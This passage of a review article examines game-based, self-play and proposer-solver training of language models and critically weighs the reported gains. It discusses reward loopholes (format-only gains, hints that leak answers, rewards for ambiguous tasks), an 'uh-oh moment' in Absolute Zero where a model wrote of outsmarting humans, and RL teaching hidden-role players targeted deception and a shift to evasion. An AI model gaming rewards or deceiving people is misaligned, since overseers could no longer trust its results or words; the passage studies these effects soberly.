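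The column for the games understates their benefit in one respect, because the control data was a strong alternative. The control problems came from datasets with known answers, and the researchers kept only the correct solutions, whereas the games needed no human answers. Competition mathematics made up 43% of the control data, yet the smallest model scored better in mathematics after imitating games (45.7%) than after imitating the control solutions (40.6%). Li and colleagues think this is because hands in many of their betting and trading games are scored by arithmetic, so the teacher's reasoning includes a lot of calculation. If so, part of the improvement comes from practice in arithmetic. Using more varied games also helped: with the number of recorded games held constant, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 increased the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. Recording more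 than about 1,000 games added almost nothing.

The self-play column may overstate what self-play contributes. None of the runs trained the imitating model with the same amount of RL on another task, so further RL on any task might have produced some of the 2.4 points. The result also depends heavily on the algorithm. With SPIRAL's baseline instead of GameSmith's, self-play on the same games added 0.2 points.

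The advantage SPIRAL found for self-play over imitation may not hold when the imitation works better. In SPIRAL, imitating the teacher's games improved the smallest model about half as much as self-play did. In GameSmith, imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games raised the same base model by 15.1 points, and self-play then added 1.9. These figures do not contradict each other, because the benchmarks differ and GameSmith's include logic puzzles, on which imitation helped most.

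### Games for teams of models

In all of these tests, one model works on a problem alone. Some applications instead have several copies of a model discuss an answer, and training on games against or alongside other players might help more there. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *MARSHAL*, which, like *SPIRAL*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, which already reasons before answering, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints. Both players earn a point for each card that either one plays correctly.

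The researchers then gave the models seven mathematics and science tests in three settings. In the first, the model worked alone. In the second, copies of the model argued opposite sides before a judge. In the third, copies worked together on the answer.

| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
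| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. Their debate results support this, since models trained on either competitive game scored higher than those trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game. But models trained on poker, which is purely competitive, scored the same on cooperation as those trained on Hanabi, which does not fit the conclusion about cooperative games.

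The comparison with SPIRAL is more telling because the SPIRAL model did slightly better alone, but the model trained on all three games was ahead by 2.6 points in debate and 2.1 in cooperation. One would expect this if the training had improved how the copies work with one another. An analysis of wrong answers in debate supports the same reading. Failures of interaction, such as ignoring what the other side wrote, fell by 11.5%, and basic faults, such as bad formatting or repetition, fell by about 7%.

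But the differences are small, and a few questions account for much of them. In the cooperative setting, the largest gain was ten points on AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest, which is three more correct answers. Those three answers and two more on another short contest make up about 70% of the average improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared their models only with an untrained one and with SPIRAL, so they cannot tell whether the same amount of mathematics training would have helped the teams as much.

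### Learning where to write the answer

A model's test score can rise without its answers getting better. The program that marks the test has to find the answer in the model's text, and it often looks for a box, a piece of mathematical markup around the final result. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and a version trained by RL on mathematics puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the first wrong. On 500 questions from that test, RL raised accuracy by 30.6 points when only boxed answers were accepted, but by 9.8 points when the same texts were marked accepting either form.

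Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of models with seven billion weights each, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. On average, 82% of the reported gain disappeared. When language models, rather than the marking program, read the answers, the figure was 77%. For a pair with 32 billion weights, it was about 2%, because that base model already used the box when asked.

Game training could give the same false impression of improved skill by teaching models how to format their answers. GameSmith's models write their moves in a box, and so does the collapsed model in SPIRAL that answers with little more than "bet". MARSHAL gives a small reward for a correctly formatted move and a large penalty for an invalid one. SPIRAL's results also fit this explanation, since base models gained most and models that could already answer properly gained little.

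Two facts limit how much answer format can explain. First, Lyu found almost no such effect on mathematics tests with written answers, because the base models already boxed nearly all of their answers. If the same is true of Qwen3-4B-Base, the effect should be confined to SPIRAL's two multiple-choice tests. Without those two, the gain is still the same 10.5 points, with the average on the six mathematics tests rising from 32.4% to 42.9%. Second, all of GameSmith's imitation runs use the same answer format, so format cannot easily account for the differences between games and other material. It could still account for part of the large gain that they share.

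Li and colleagues also trained a control model to box the teacher's moves without the teacher's reasoning. Its average fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. This shows that a box alone does not help, but the model had also learned to skip its reasoning, which would hide any benefit from the format. A cleaner control would be to use Lyu's method to re-mark the saved answers from before and after game training with a program that accepts both forms, which requires no new training. SPIRAL reports no such check, and none of Lyu's models had trained on games.

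### Rewards that carry no information

Format can also change how well a model reasons, and a better marking program would not remove that effect. Lyu cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a reward for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as with a reward for correct answers. Apparently the model already had useful habits from its earlier training, and almost any RL could bring them out. Most of the models in the game experiments belong to the same Qwen family, so their gains might have little to do with who won the games.

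The right control would keep the games, the prompts and the number of updates but decide each winner by a coin toss. If the mathematics scores still rose, playing well would not be the cause. The failed run against a random opponent, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence on this point, is a poor substitute for this control. Beating a random player still requires some skill, so the reward carried information. The training also collapsed, which would have hidden any benefit.

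The runs against fixed language models are more useful. Training on Kuhn poker against Gemini left the model at 33.4% on the eight tests, and training against Mistral left it at 29.6%. Both scores are below its starting point of 34.0%, while self-play on the same game reached 43.4%. Practice with the game's prompts and answer format was clearly not enough to raise the score. However, these runs do not replace the coin-toss control. Early in training the model almost never beat Gemini, so its rewards hardly varied, whereas self-play keeps changing the weights even if the game results mean little.

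Outside games, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports both controls for RL on logical proofs. With the same data and training budget, a reward for format alone lowered the average on other tests by 0.03 points, and a random reward lowered it by 1.33. So uninformative rewards do not help every model on every task. In SPIRAL, Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama-family model, gained 8.0 points, which also counts against an explanation specific to Qwen. However, its developers had trained it further to respond well to RL, so it is not a typical Llama model.

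### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a real improvement in answers may come from abilities the model already had. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. Its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. RL might raise its success on the first attempt to 60% without teaching it anything new. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead when k is large. Lyu cites work by Yue and colleagues (2025) on models trained with verifiable rewards, in which the trained models led at small k but their base models overtook them at large k.

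SPIRAL and GameSmith report the average success rate of single attempts, which cannot settle the matter. SPIRAL generated 32 answers to every question in three of its mathematics contests, so the researchers could calculate pass@32 without generating more.

The closest published result comes from puzzles without an opponent. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles and no mathematics. Its pass@32 on a set of hard olympiad problems rose from 16.0% to 36.0%, which is evidence that training on one kind of problem can extend what a model can solve in another. But the model was trained first to imitate worked solutions and then with RL, and the figure covers both stages, so the gain may have come from the imitation.

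This explanation weakens the case for game training less than the other two do. A model that solves a problem six times in ten is more useful than one that solves it once in ten, even if it learned nothing new. But the explanation also weakens the larger hope that self-play could take a model beyond what its training text contains, as it took AlphaZero beyond human play.

### The size of the models

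The largest model these three projects trained has about twelve billion weights, and most have between four and nine billion. Their results therefore do not show how training on the same games would affect a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

The results for stronger small models suggest modest gains at best. Liu and colleagues also applied self-play to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which already scored about 74% on their eight tests. They claim an improvement of 2 points, but their scores for the individual tests average 74.3% before and 75.3% after, a gain of 1.0 point. Frontier models have had far more training in reasoning than this one. If games mainly bring out habits that such training also instils, playing them would add little to frontier models' scores on tests like these.

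Training on games could also work better with larger models. Lyu's 32-billion-weight pair showed almost no illusory gain from format, although one pair is not enough to tell whether its size, its training method or its base model was responsible. A larger model could also learn games far richer than three-card poker, which have more strategy to carry over. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect that better instruction within a game matters. It trains Qwen3-4B-Base on moves that a search procedure has ranked by their consequences. The model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. This is again a four-billion-weight base model, the kind for which almost every method in this field has its largest reported gains.

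## What happens when one agent sets the tasks and another solves them?

GameSmith trains the model that plays its games but not the models that write them. In proposer and solver training, the agent that writes the tasks, called the proposer, learns too. It earns a reward for tasks that suit the solver's current ability, and the solver earns a reward for correct answers. The tasks can be ordinary math or programming problems, which are closer to the work developers want from a model than three-card poker is.

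### One round of training

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model play both roles with short Python programs. A task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns, with one of the three missing. The solver must predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A round of the "predict the output" or "find an input" kind has five steps:

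1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different one. Suppose it writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, with the input [5, 2, 9].
2. Python runs the program and records the output, 5. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky modules or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt. If the task is to find an input that gives 5, then [1, 5] is as good as the original.
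4. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. One update to the shared weights trains both roles, with a separate baseline for each combination of role and task type, much as SPIRAL has one for each game and seat.

Because Python computes the answer, the proposer does not need to know it and can set tasks that the same model cannot yet solve reliably. The loop started from one program that returns its input unchanged, and no person wrote any further tasks.

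### How hard should a task be?

The proposer's reward has to favour tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the solver would learn little from impossible or trivial ones. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver failed would do best by setting impossible tasks, and one rewarded whenever the solver succeeded would set trivial tasks.

Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that the system marks as correct. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when p is ½. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, uses exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the results. This reward also peaks when p is ½.

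| Share of attempts marked right | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer seven times as much for a task that the solver usually fails as for one that the solver usually gets right. R-Zero and SPICE reward those two tasks equally and give the most reward for a task that the solver gets right half the time.

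Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe their reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. This is roughly true on average, because the solver often fails every attempt at a very hard task, and the proposer then gets no reward. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with a true chance of success q, the proposer's average reward is 1 − q − (1 − q)⁸, where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. This average is 0.53 when q is 12.5%, peaks at 0.65 when q is about 26%, and falls to 0.50 when q is 50%. With more attempts, the peak moves towards harder tasks.

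In SPICE, Liu and colleagues compared these rewards, keeping the rest of the training the same. The unweighted average across eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning was 41.9% with Absolute Zero's reward, 44.1% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. (The paper gives overall averages of 40.7% and 43.6% for the first two, which do not match its individual test scores.) Aiming for a 50% success rate added two or three points, and the exact shape of the reward curve mattered less.

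### What checks the answer

For most questions, no program can compute the answer, so R-Zero uses a majority vote. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. After its turn, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. The solver then trains on the questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers matched the key. In R-Zero's formula, p therefore measures how often the solver's answers match its own most common answer, which may differ from how often it is right.

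In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and uses it to write a question and its answer. The solver then has to answer the question without seeing the passage. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, an early version of the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the text states. A later version described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave three of the measurements, and asked for the distance to the star.

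*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the loop to larger programs. One model plays both a bug-injection agent and a bug-solving agent, each with a command line and an editor. The injector breaks a working codebase, and the system runs the code to confirm that the bug is present and reproducible. The solver's repair must pass the tests that define the bug. A failed repair becomes a new, "higher-order" bug, so the solver also practises fixing its own mistakes.

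SPICE reran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the same models. It also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a proposer that did not learn. The table gives average scores on the eleven tests.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
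| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Every method helped every model, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. First, a base model's score depends heavily on how a test elicits its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, SPICE reports a score of 72.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while R-Zero reports 87.8%. All four methods raise the lower figure to around 90%, so much of that rise may have little to do with mathematics. Second, 19 of SPICE's 44 individual scores equal, to the decimal, the best score in the other columns. So many exact ties are surprising, and SPICE's lead needs independent confirmation.

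Absolute Zero's training raised a seven-billion-weight model specialised in code from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding, for a final average of 50.4%. The best earlier model of this size in the comparison averaged 48.6% after training on 57,000 human-chosen problems, but it started from the ordinary version of the model. From that same start, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, so it nearly matched training on human-chosen problems without using any.

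### Broken tasks and wrong answers

A question can look hard because it is defective. Suppose a question has two readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them. R-Zero's proposer earns the maximum reward because half the answers agree, even though the question has no single right answer. R-Zero's filter removes questions whose answers scatter widely, but it keeps questions with an even split.

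The filter still matters. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, barely above the untrained model's 26.3%. They attribute the drop to ambiguous or ill-posed questions, though without the filter the solver was also training on questions that were too easy.

SPICE's reward has a similar loophole for multiple-choice questions. If a question has four options and no way to work out the answer, a solver that guesses will be right in about two of eight attempts. For two correct answers, the formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.82 out of a possible 1. The source document makes the answer more likely to be a real fact, but doesn't guarantee that the question makes sense without the passage. Running code is a stricter check because it determines the answer, but even a valid program may be a pointless puzzle.

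Majority votes can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the solver gets a question right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 50% of the time. The mistake usually wins the vote, and training then makes it more common. More votes do not help, because the mistake is the solver's most common answer. The proposer's reward makes this worse by favouring questions on which only about half the answers agree, where the vote is least reliable. Liu and colleagues report in SPICE that the accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys fell from 79% to 63% during training.

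### Rewarding the gap between two solvers

A success rate near zero cannot distinguish a hard task from an impossible one, but a second solver can. This is the idea behind PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues. It belongs to unsupervised environment design, a field in which a program learns to build training environments such as mazes. PAIRED has a designer, a learner and a second solver on the designer's side, and the designer earns

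regret = second solver's reward − learner's reward

The regret is 0 in a maze with no exit, where both solvers earn 0, and in an empty room, where both earn 1. If the second solver escapes nine times in ten and the learner three times in ten, the regret is 0.6, and the second solver's success proves that the maze has a way out. The learner trains to reduce the regret, while the designer looks for mazes that increase it. The method depends on the second solver being better than the learner at something, because the designer earns nothing when the two are equally good, even if the maze is useful.

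*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to language models. The designer writes a hint of a few sentences and a complete environment as a Python program, with rules, scoring and often many turns of play. The learner plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the regret is its average score with the hint minus its average score without it. In one task about an audio signal, the learner averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. The same model designs the environment, writes the hint and plays, so SPADE needs no second solver.

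The hint also creates a loophole. A designer could invent an arbitrary guessing game and reveal the solution in the hint, which would produce high regret but teach the learner nothing. SPADE's instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one hint gave the learner the required pattern "almost outright". On that task, the average reward rose from 0 to 1.

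Regret also plays a smaller part in SPADE than its description suggests, making up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is highest when the learner wins between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close to R-Zero's rule. For the two smaller models, the measured regret was below zero for long stretches, and SPADE counts negative regret as zero. Those models still improved by 5.2 and 5.7 points, so the target success rate probably accounts for much of the gain. One test replaced both parts of the reward with a single reward based on how far the results differed from their recent average. The largest model reached 55.9% with that reward and 58.3% with SPADE's mixture, but because both parts changed at once, the test does not isolate the effect of regret.

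The largest model has 30 billion weights, more than any model in the game experiments, and had already learned to follow instructions. The table compares SPADE with two kinds of training on fixed sets of environments, by average score on eight tests.

| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Games the model wrote before training | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
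| 400 environments built by people | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

For the largest model, the gain averaged 13 points on four sets of generated puzzles but only 3 on the two mathematics contests and the tests of science and coding. SPADE's designer wrote games to exercise skills such as logical deduction and pattern recognition, so the puzzles resembled the training more than the other tests did. A separate version, trained on simulated tools, improved most on a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0% to 75.9%. Liu and colleagues link the size of these gains to how closely each test resembles the training environments.

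### Shrinking variety

A proposer that finds one kind of task that earns reward tends to keep producing it, since each success makes similar tasks more likely. SPADE limits this repetition by giving the designer fresh documents to work from. Measured by text similarity, every 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones with documents and 4 without. The designer without documents once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

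The variety seems to come from the documents. A designer with documents but no training and no memory of past environments scored 70, slightly more than the full system. In SPICE, removing the documents lowered the average test score from 43.9% to 40.7%, but it also removed the source of reliable answers.

R-Zero penalizes questions in a batch that share much of their wording. If a fifth of the batch consists of near-copies, each copy loses 0.2 from its reward. Without this penalty, the mathematics average fell by 3.3 points. Absolute Zero shows the proposer earlier tasks and asks for something different, and removing those examples lowered its mathematics score by 5.3 points. Rewarding variety directly is riskier. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ivison (2026) in which proposers learned to exploit such rewards. In that work, a supply of outside documents kept the tasks varied the longest.

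### When the gains stop

Even with its filter and penalty, R-Zero improved models for only a few rounds. The table shows average mathematics scores for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Weights | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

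Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models go longer before their performance declines, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and the middle one partly recovered in the last round. The gains more clearly came early, with the largest model making 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round. We would expect this if the loop mainly brings out abilities the model already has, as game training may do. The decline could then come from the worsening answer keys, though Huang and colleagues also saw it as a sign of deeper instability in the method.

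*MM-Zero* (2026) also trains models without outside data, but its models read images. It raised an eight-billion-weight model from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after the fifth, when it reached 56.6%. R-Zero's fourth-round drop is therefore not a general limit, though these results do not show that improvement can continue indefinitely.

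A proposer that keeps learning should also delay when the tasks become too easy. To test whether both roles were improving, SPICE froze one at a time. A frozen solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer trained. When the proposer was frozen instead, training raised the solver's success rate from 55% to 85%. The later proposers' questions might include more broken ones, which would also lower the success rate, but the second result shows that the solver improved on questions from the same proposer.

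The benefit of training the proposer varies widely. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the final average by just 1.4 points. In R-Zero, the four-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% in mathematics with an untrained proposer and 49.9% with a trained one. SPADE compared its full system with training on a fixed set of environments that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, wrote from documents. Training on the fixed set peaked at an average of 53.0% around step 175, while the full system reached 58.3% and stayed strong late in its 400 steps. The full system also had a memory of past environments, which the fixed set lacked. Removing only that memory lowered the result to 53.2%, so the memory may explain as much of the advantage as training the proposer does.

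### An alarming line of reasoning

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing text in its reasoning after training. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and quote an example in which the model describes an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

This is weak evidence that the loop gives models hostile goals. Zhao and colleagues mention several such passages but don't report how often they occur. They also don't compare the trained model with the original or with one trained on ordinary mathematics, so Llama might have written such sentences before the training. The words would also fit a model writing a hard puzzle, since the proposer earns the most reward when the solver usually fails. The researchers don't describe any harmful action that followed from the reasoning.

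The passages do give developers a reason to monitor these runs. In ordinary RL, people can inspect the problems before training starts, but a proposer writes new ones throughout training. Absolute Zero checks only whether a program runs safely and consistently. Zhao and colleagues say their work leaves open how to manage such self-improving systems safely.

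## What do games of conversation and hidden roles teach?

Code cannot check whether an argument was persuasive or a compromise was fair the way it can check the answer to a programming puzzle, so most developers who train models for social tasks have another language model judge the conversation. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) argues that such judges are expensive and unreliable, and that a learner can exploit their weaknesses. Hidden-role games need no judge because the rules determine the winner, however freely the players talk.

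In the version of Werewolf that He and colleagues use, two werewolves face four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim and the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. The Witch can save one victim and poison one player per game. Each day, every living player speaks once before they vote on whom to execute. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

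A single vote can decide a game of Werewolf with four villagers and two werewolves. If the werewolves kill a villager on the first night, three villagers remain. If the group then executes another villager, the numbers are equal and the werewolves win. If the three villagers instead agree on a werewolf, they can outvote the other two players.

Much of the research on these games is about how to give credit to the right sentences, since a villager may accuse an innocent player and still win because the Seer persuades everyone else.

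### From separate planners to judged replies

Early systems avoided this problem by separating strategy from talk. Cicero, which researchers at Meta built in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, had a planner that chose the moves and a dialogue model that negotiated with the other players. Some Werewolf programs used a similar division. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise one that reduces what players say to structured facts for its planner. That planner no longer worked when the researchers replaced one of the game's roles with a new one.

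In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself on a game based on Among Us, where a crew has to identify an impostor. They rewarded messages for changing what the other players believed, which gave the model feedback before the game ended.

MaKTO, a method from Ye and colleagues, labels individual replies as good or bad. Their model first imitated 331 games by experienced players, who had written down the reasons for their decisions. It then played against a mixed group of other models. Fixed rules labelled most votes and night actions. For example, poisoning a werewolf counted as good, and a werewolf sparing everyone at night counted as bad. A speech counted as bad if the group then voted the speaker out. GPT-4o also checked speeches for contradictions and false statements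 about the game, so the method still relies partly on a model as judge.

MaKTO's largest model, with 72 billion weights, won 61% of its games on average, compared with 55% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate people. It won 12 of 20 games when it filled a whole team against experienced human players, but 20 games are too few to show that it was better than they were.

Ye and colleagues also tested a simpler rule on a model with 14 billion weights. They labelled everything the winners did as good and everything the losers did as bad. With these labels, this stage of training lowered the model's average win rate from 49.6% to 45.8%, whereas labels for individual steps raised it to 54.5%.

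### Training on the result alone

He et al. nevertheless rewarded only the game's result, apart from a penalty for output the program could not read. They trained models on three hidden-role games and tested them on those games and three others.

| Game | Used for | Hidden side | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves | They equal or outnumber the villagers |
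| Undercover | Training | Two players with a slightly different secret word | One of them is left with one other player |
| Insider | Training | One player who knows the word the others must guess | The group guesses the word but fails to vote for the Insider |
| Spyfall | Testing | One spy who does not know the others' location | The spy is left with one other player |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies | Three missions fail |
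| Chameleon | Testing | One player who does not know the secret word | The group accuses someone else, or the Chameleon names the word |

The models first imitated turns from 292 games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B had won. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained controlled one seat. Frozen copies of the model from the imitation stage played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team.

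For each update, the program deals 36 games and plays each deal eight times with the same roles and seats. The eight games form one group for group relative policy optimization, so a player gets no extra credit for having an easy role. The main run made 180 updates and played about 52,000 games. Lucky wins can give credit to bad remarks, but this error is more likely to average out over so many games. That may be why learning from results worked here when the win-or-lose labels in MaKTO did not.

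In the tests, the trained model controlled a whole team. The table shows its win rate (%) against Gemma-3-27B over 360 games of each kind.

| Model | Games | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training games | 29.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | New games | 19.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Training games | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | New games | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 |
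| Qwen3-32B | Training games | 42.2 | 61.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | New games | 45.8 | 48.3 | 55.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, imitation and RL each accounted for about half of the gain on the training games. On the new games, imitation made almost no difference, while RL added nearly 15 points. Written advice helped much less. With a strategy guide that GPT-5 wrote for each game, the untrained model won 41.7% of the training games and 42.8% of the new ones.

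The improvement on the training games is reliable. A second run reached 81.4%, and ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 75.0%. The improvement on the new games is less certain, because He and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on those same games. The second run reached 51.4% on them after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below the 39.7% the model scored after imitation, before RL began. The ten smaller runs all finished above 39.7% and averaged 45.8%, so a typical gain is probably closer to 6 points than to 15.

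### Voting together and copying each other

The clearest change in behaviour was that players on the larger team learned to vote together. The share of their votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82% after RL in the training games, and from 47% to 64% in the new games. Players also called for a vote against a named person in 32% of their speeches, up from 8%. In Werewolf, the Seer more often revealed what it had learned. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37.

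Some of this coordination was plain copying, which is an effective way for players to show how they will vote. He and colleagues counted a speech as a near-copy if at least 60% of its words overlapped with those of an earlier one. Near-copies made up 19% of speeches after imitation, 52% after 120 updates of RL and 43% after 180. In one game of Werewolf, the Seer accused two players of turning the group against a villager called Shirley. The other villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They then voted out a werewolf and won.

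Hidden players copied their opponents to blend in. In Chameleon, each player gives a one-word clue to show that they know the secret word. One hidden player repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then joined in accusing an innocent player, whom the group voted out. A model rated how believable the players were, and its average score fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10 as copying peaked, then recovered when copying declined later in training.

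Training for longer made the model worse at new games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate on the training games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, while its win rate on the new games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%, a loss of 35 wins. Two hidden roles account for all of this loss. Spies in Resistance won 27 of their 60 games, down from 52, and Chameleons won 40, down from 58, while the other roles improved slightly overall.

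The reasons were simple mistakes. A spy on a mission can secretly play a card that makes it fail. Spies did this 64% of the time after imitation, 98% after 180 updates and 60% after 240. So part of the temporary gain on new games probably came from this one easy habit, which further training undid. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word, but the success rate of these guesses fell from 92% to 37%. One Chameleon said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed "moo", its own clue.

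### One seat, one team or both

He and colleagues also tried giving the learner every seat on one team, or every seat on both teams (self-play). All three methods improved at a similar rate at first. Self-play reached 68.6% on the training games after 40 updates without training against Gemma. It then collapsed around update 90, when the model began writing until it reached the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All twelve runs that trained a single seat finished without collapsing.

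The evidence that single-seat training carries over better to new games is weaker. Whole-team training reached 80.3% on the training games and about 47% on the new ones, where the best single-seat run reached 54.4%. But the ten smaller single-seat runs finished between 40.6% and 50.8%, so the difference may be due to chance.

In *SPIRAL*, by contrast, self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent. The difference may again come from how evenly the players were matched, since Qwen3-4B was already winning more than half its training games against Gemma when RL began.

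### Finding hidden players and hiding from others

He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, to see whether it had only learned to beat Gemma. The table shows Qwen3-4B's win rate over all six games, in percent.

| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger team | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
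| Larger team | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Hidden side | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden side | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

When the model played on the larger team, RL helped about as much against Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent, as against Gemma, its training opponent. On the hidden side, RL added 22.5 points against Gemma but none against Qwen, although imitation had improved its play there against both. He and colleagues suggest that RL taught the model to deceive its particular training opponent.

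The two sides also face different tasks in these tests. The trained model plays every seat on the larger team, so its players can win largely by coordinating with copies of themselves, while a hidden player has to mislead a different model. The results therefore do not show that a trained villager could persuade teammates running on another model.

RL also changed how hidden players deceived the others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled their speeches without being told which version of the model had produced them. Accusations against players they knew to be innocent rose from 22% of speeches after imitation to 34% after 180 updates of RL and 40% after 240. Knowingly false statements of fact fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%, excluding Undercover. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but "I find Robert suspicious" is much harder to disprove. When He and colleagues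 tested the model's honesty outside games, they found a related shift from outright falsehood to evasion.

### When winning is not enough

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, are less optimistic about rewarding only the result. They trained one player among fixed models in six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in three other games it showed little lasting improvement. Only Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, had a fairly high reward throughout, averaging 0.61. The learner's role kept changing during these training games, so some of the variation reflects which roles it happened to get.

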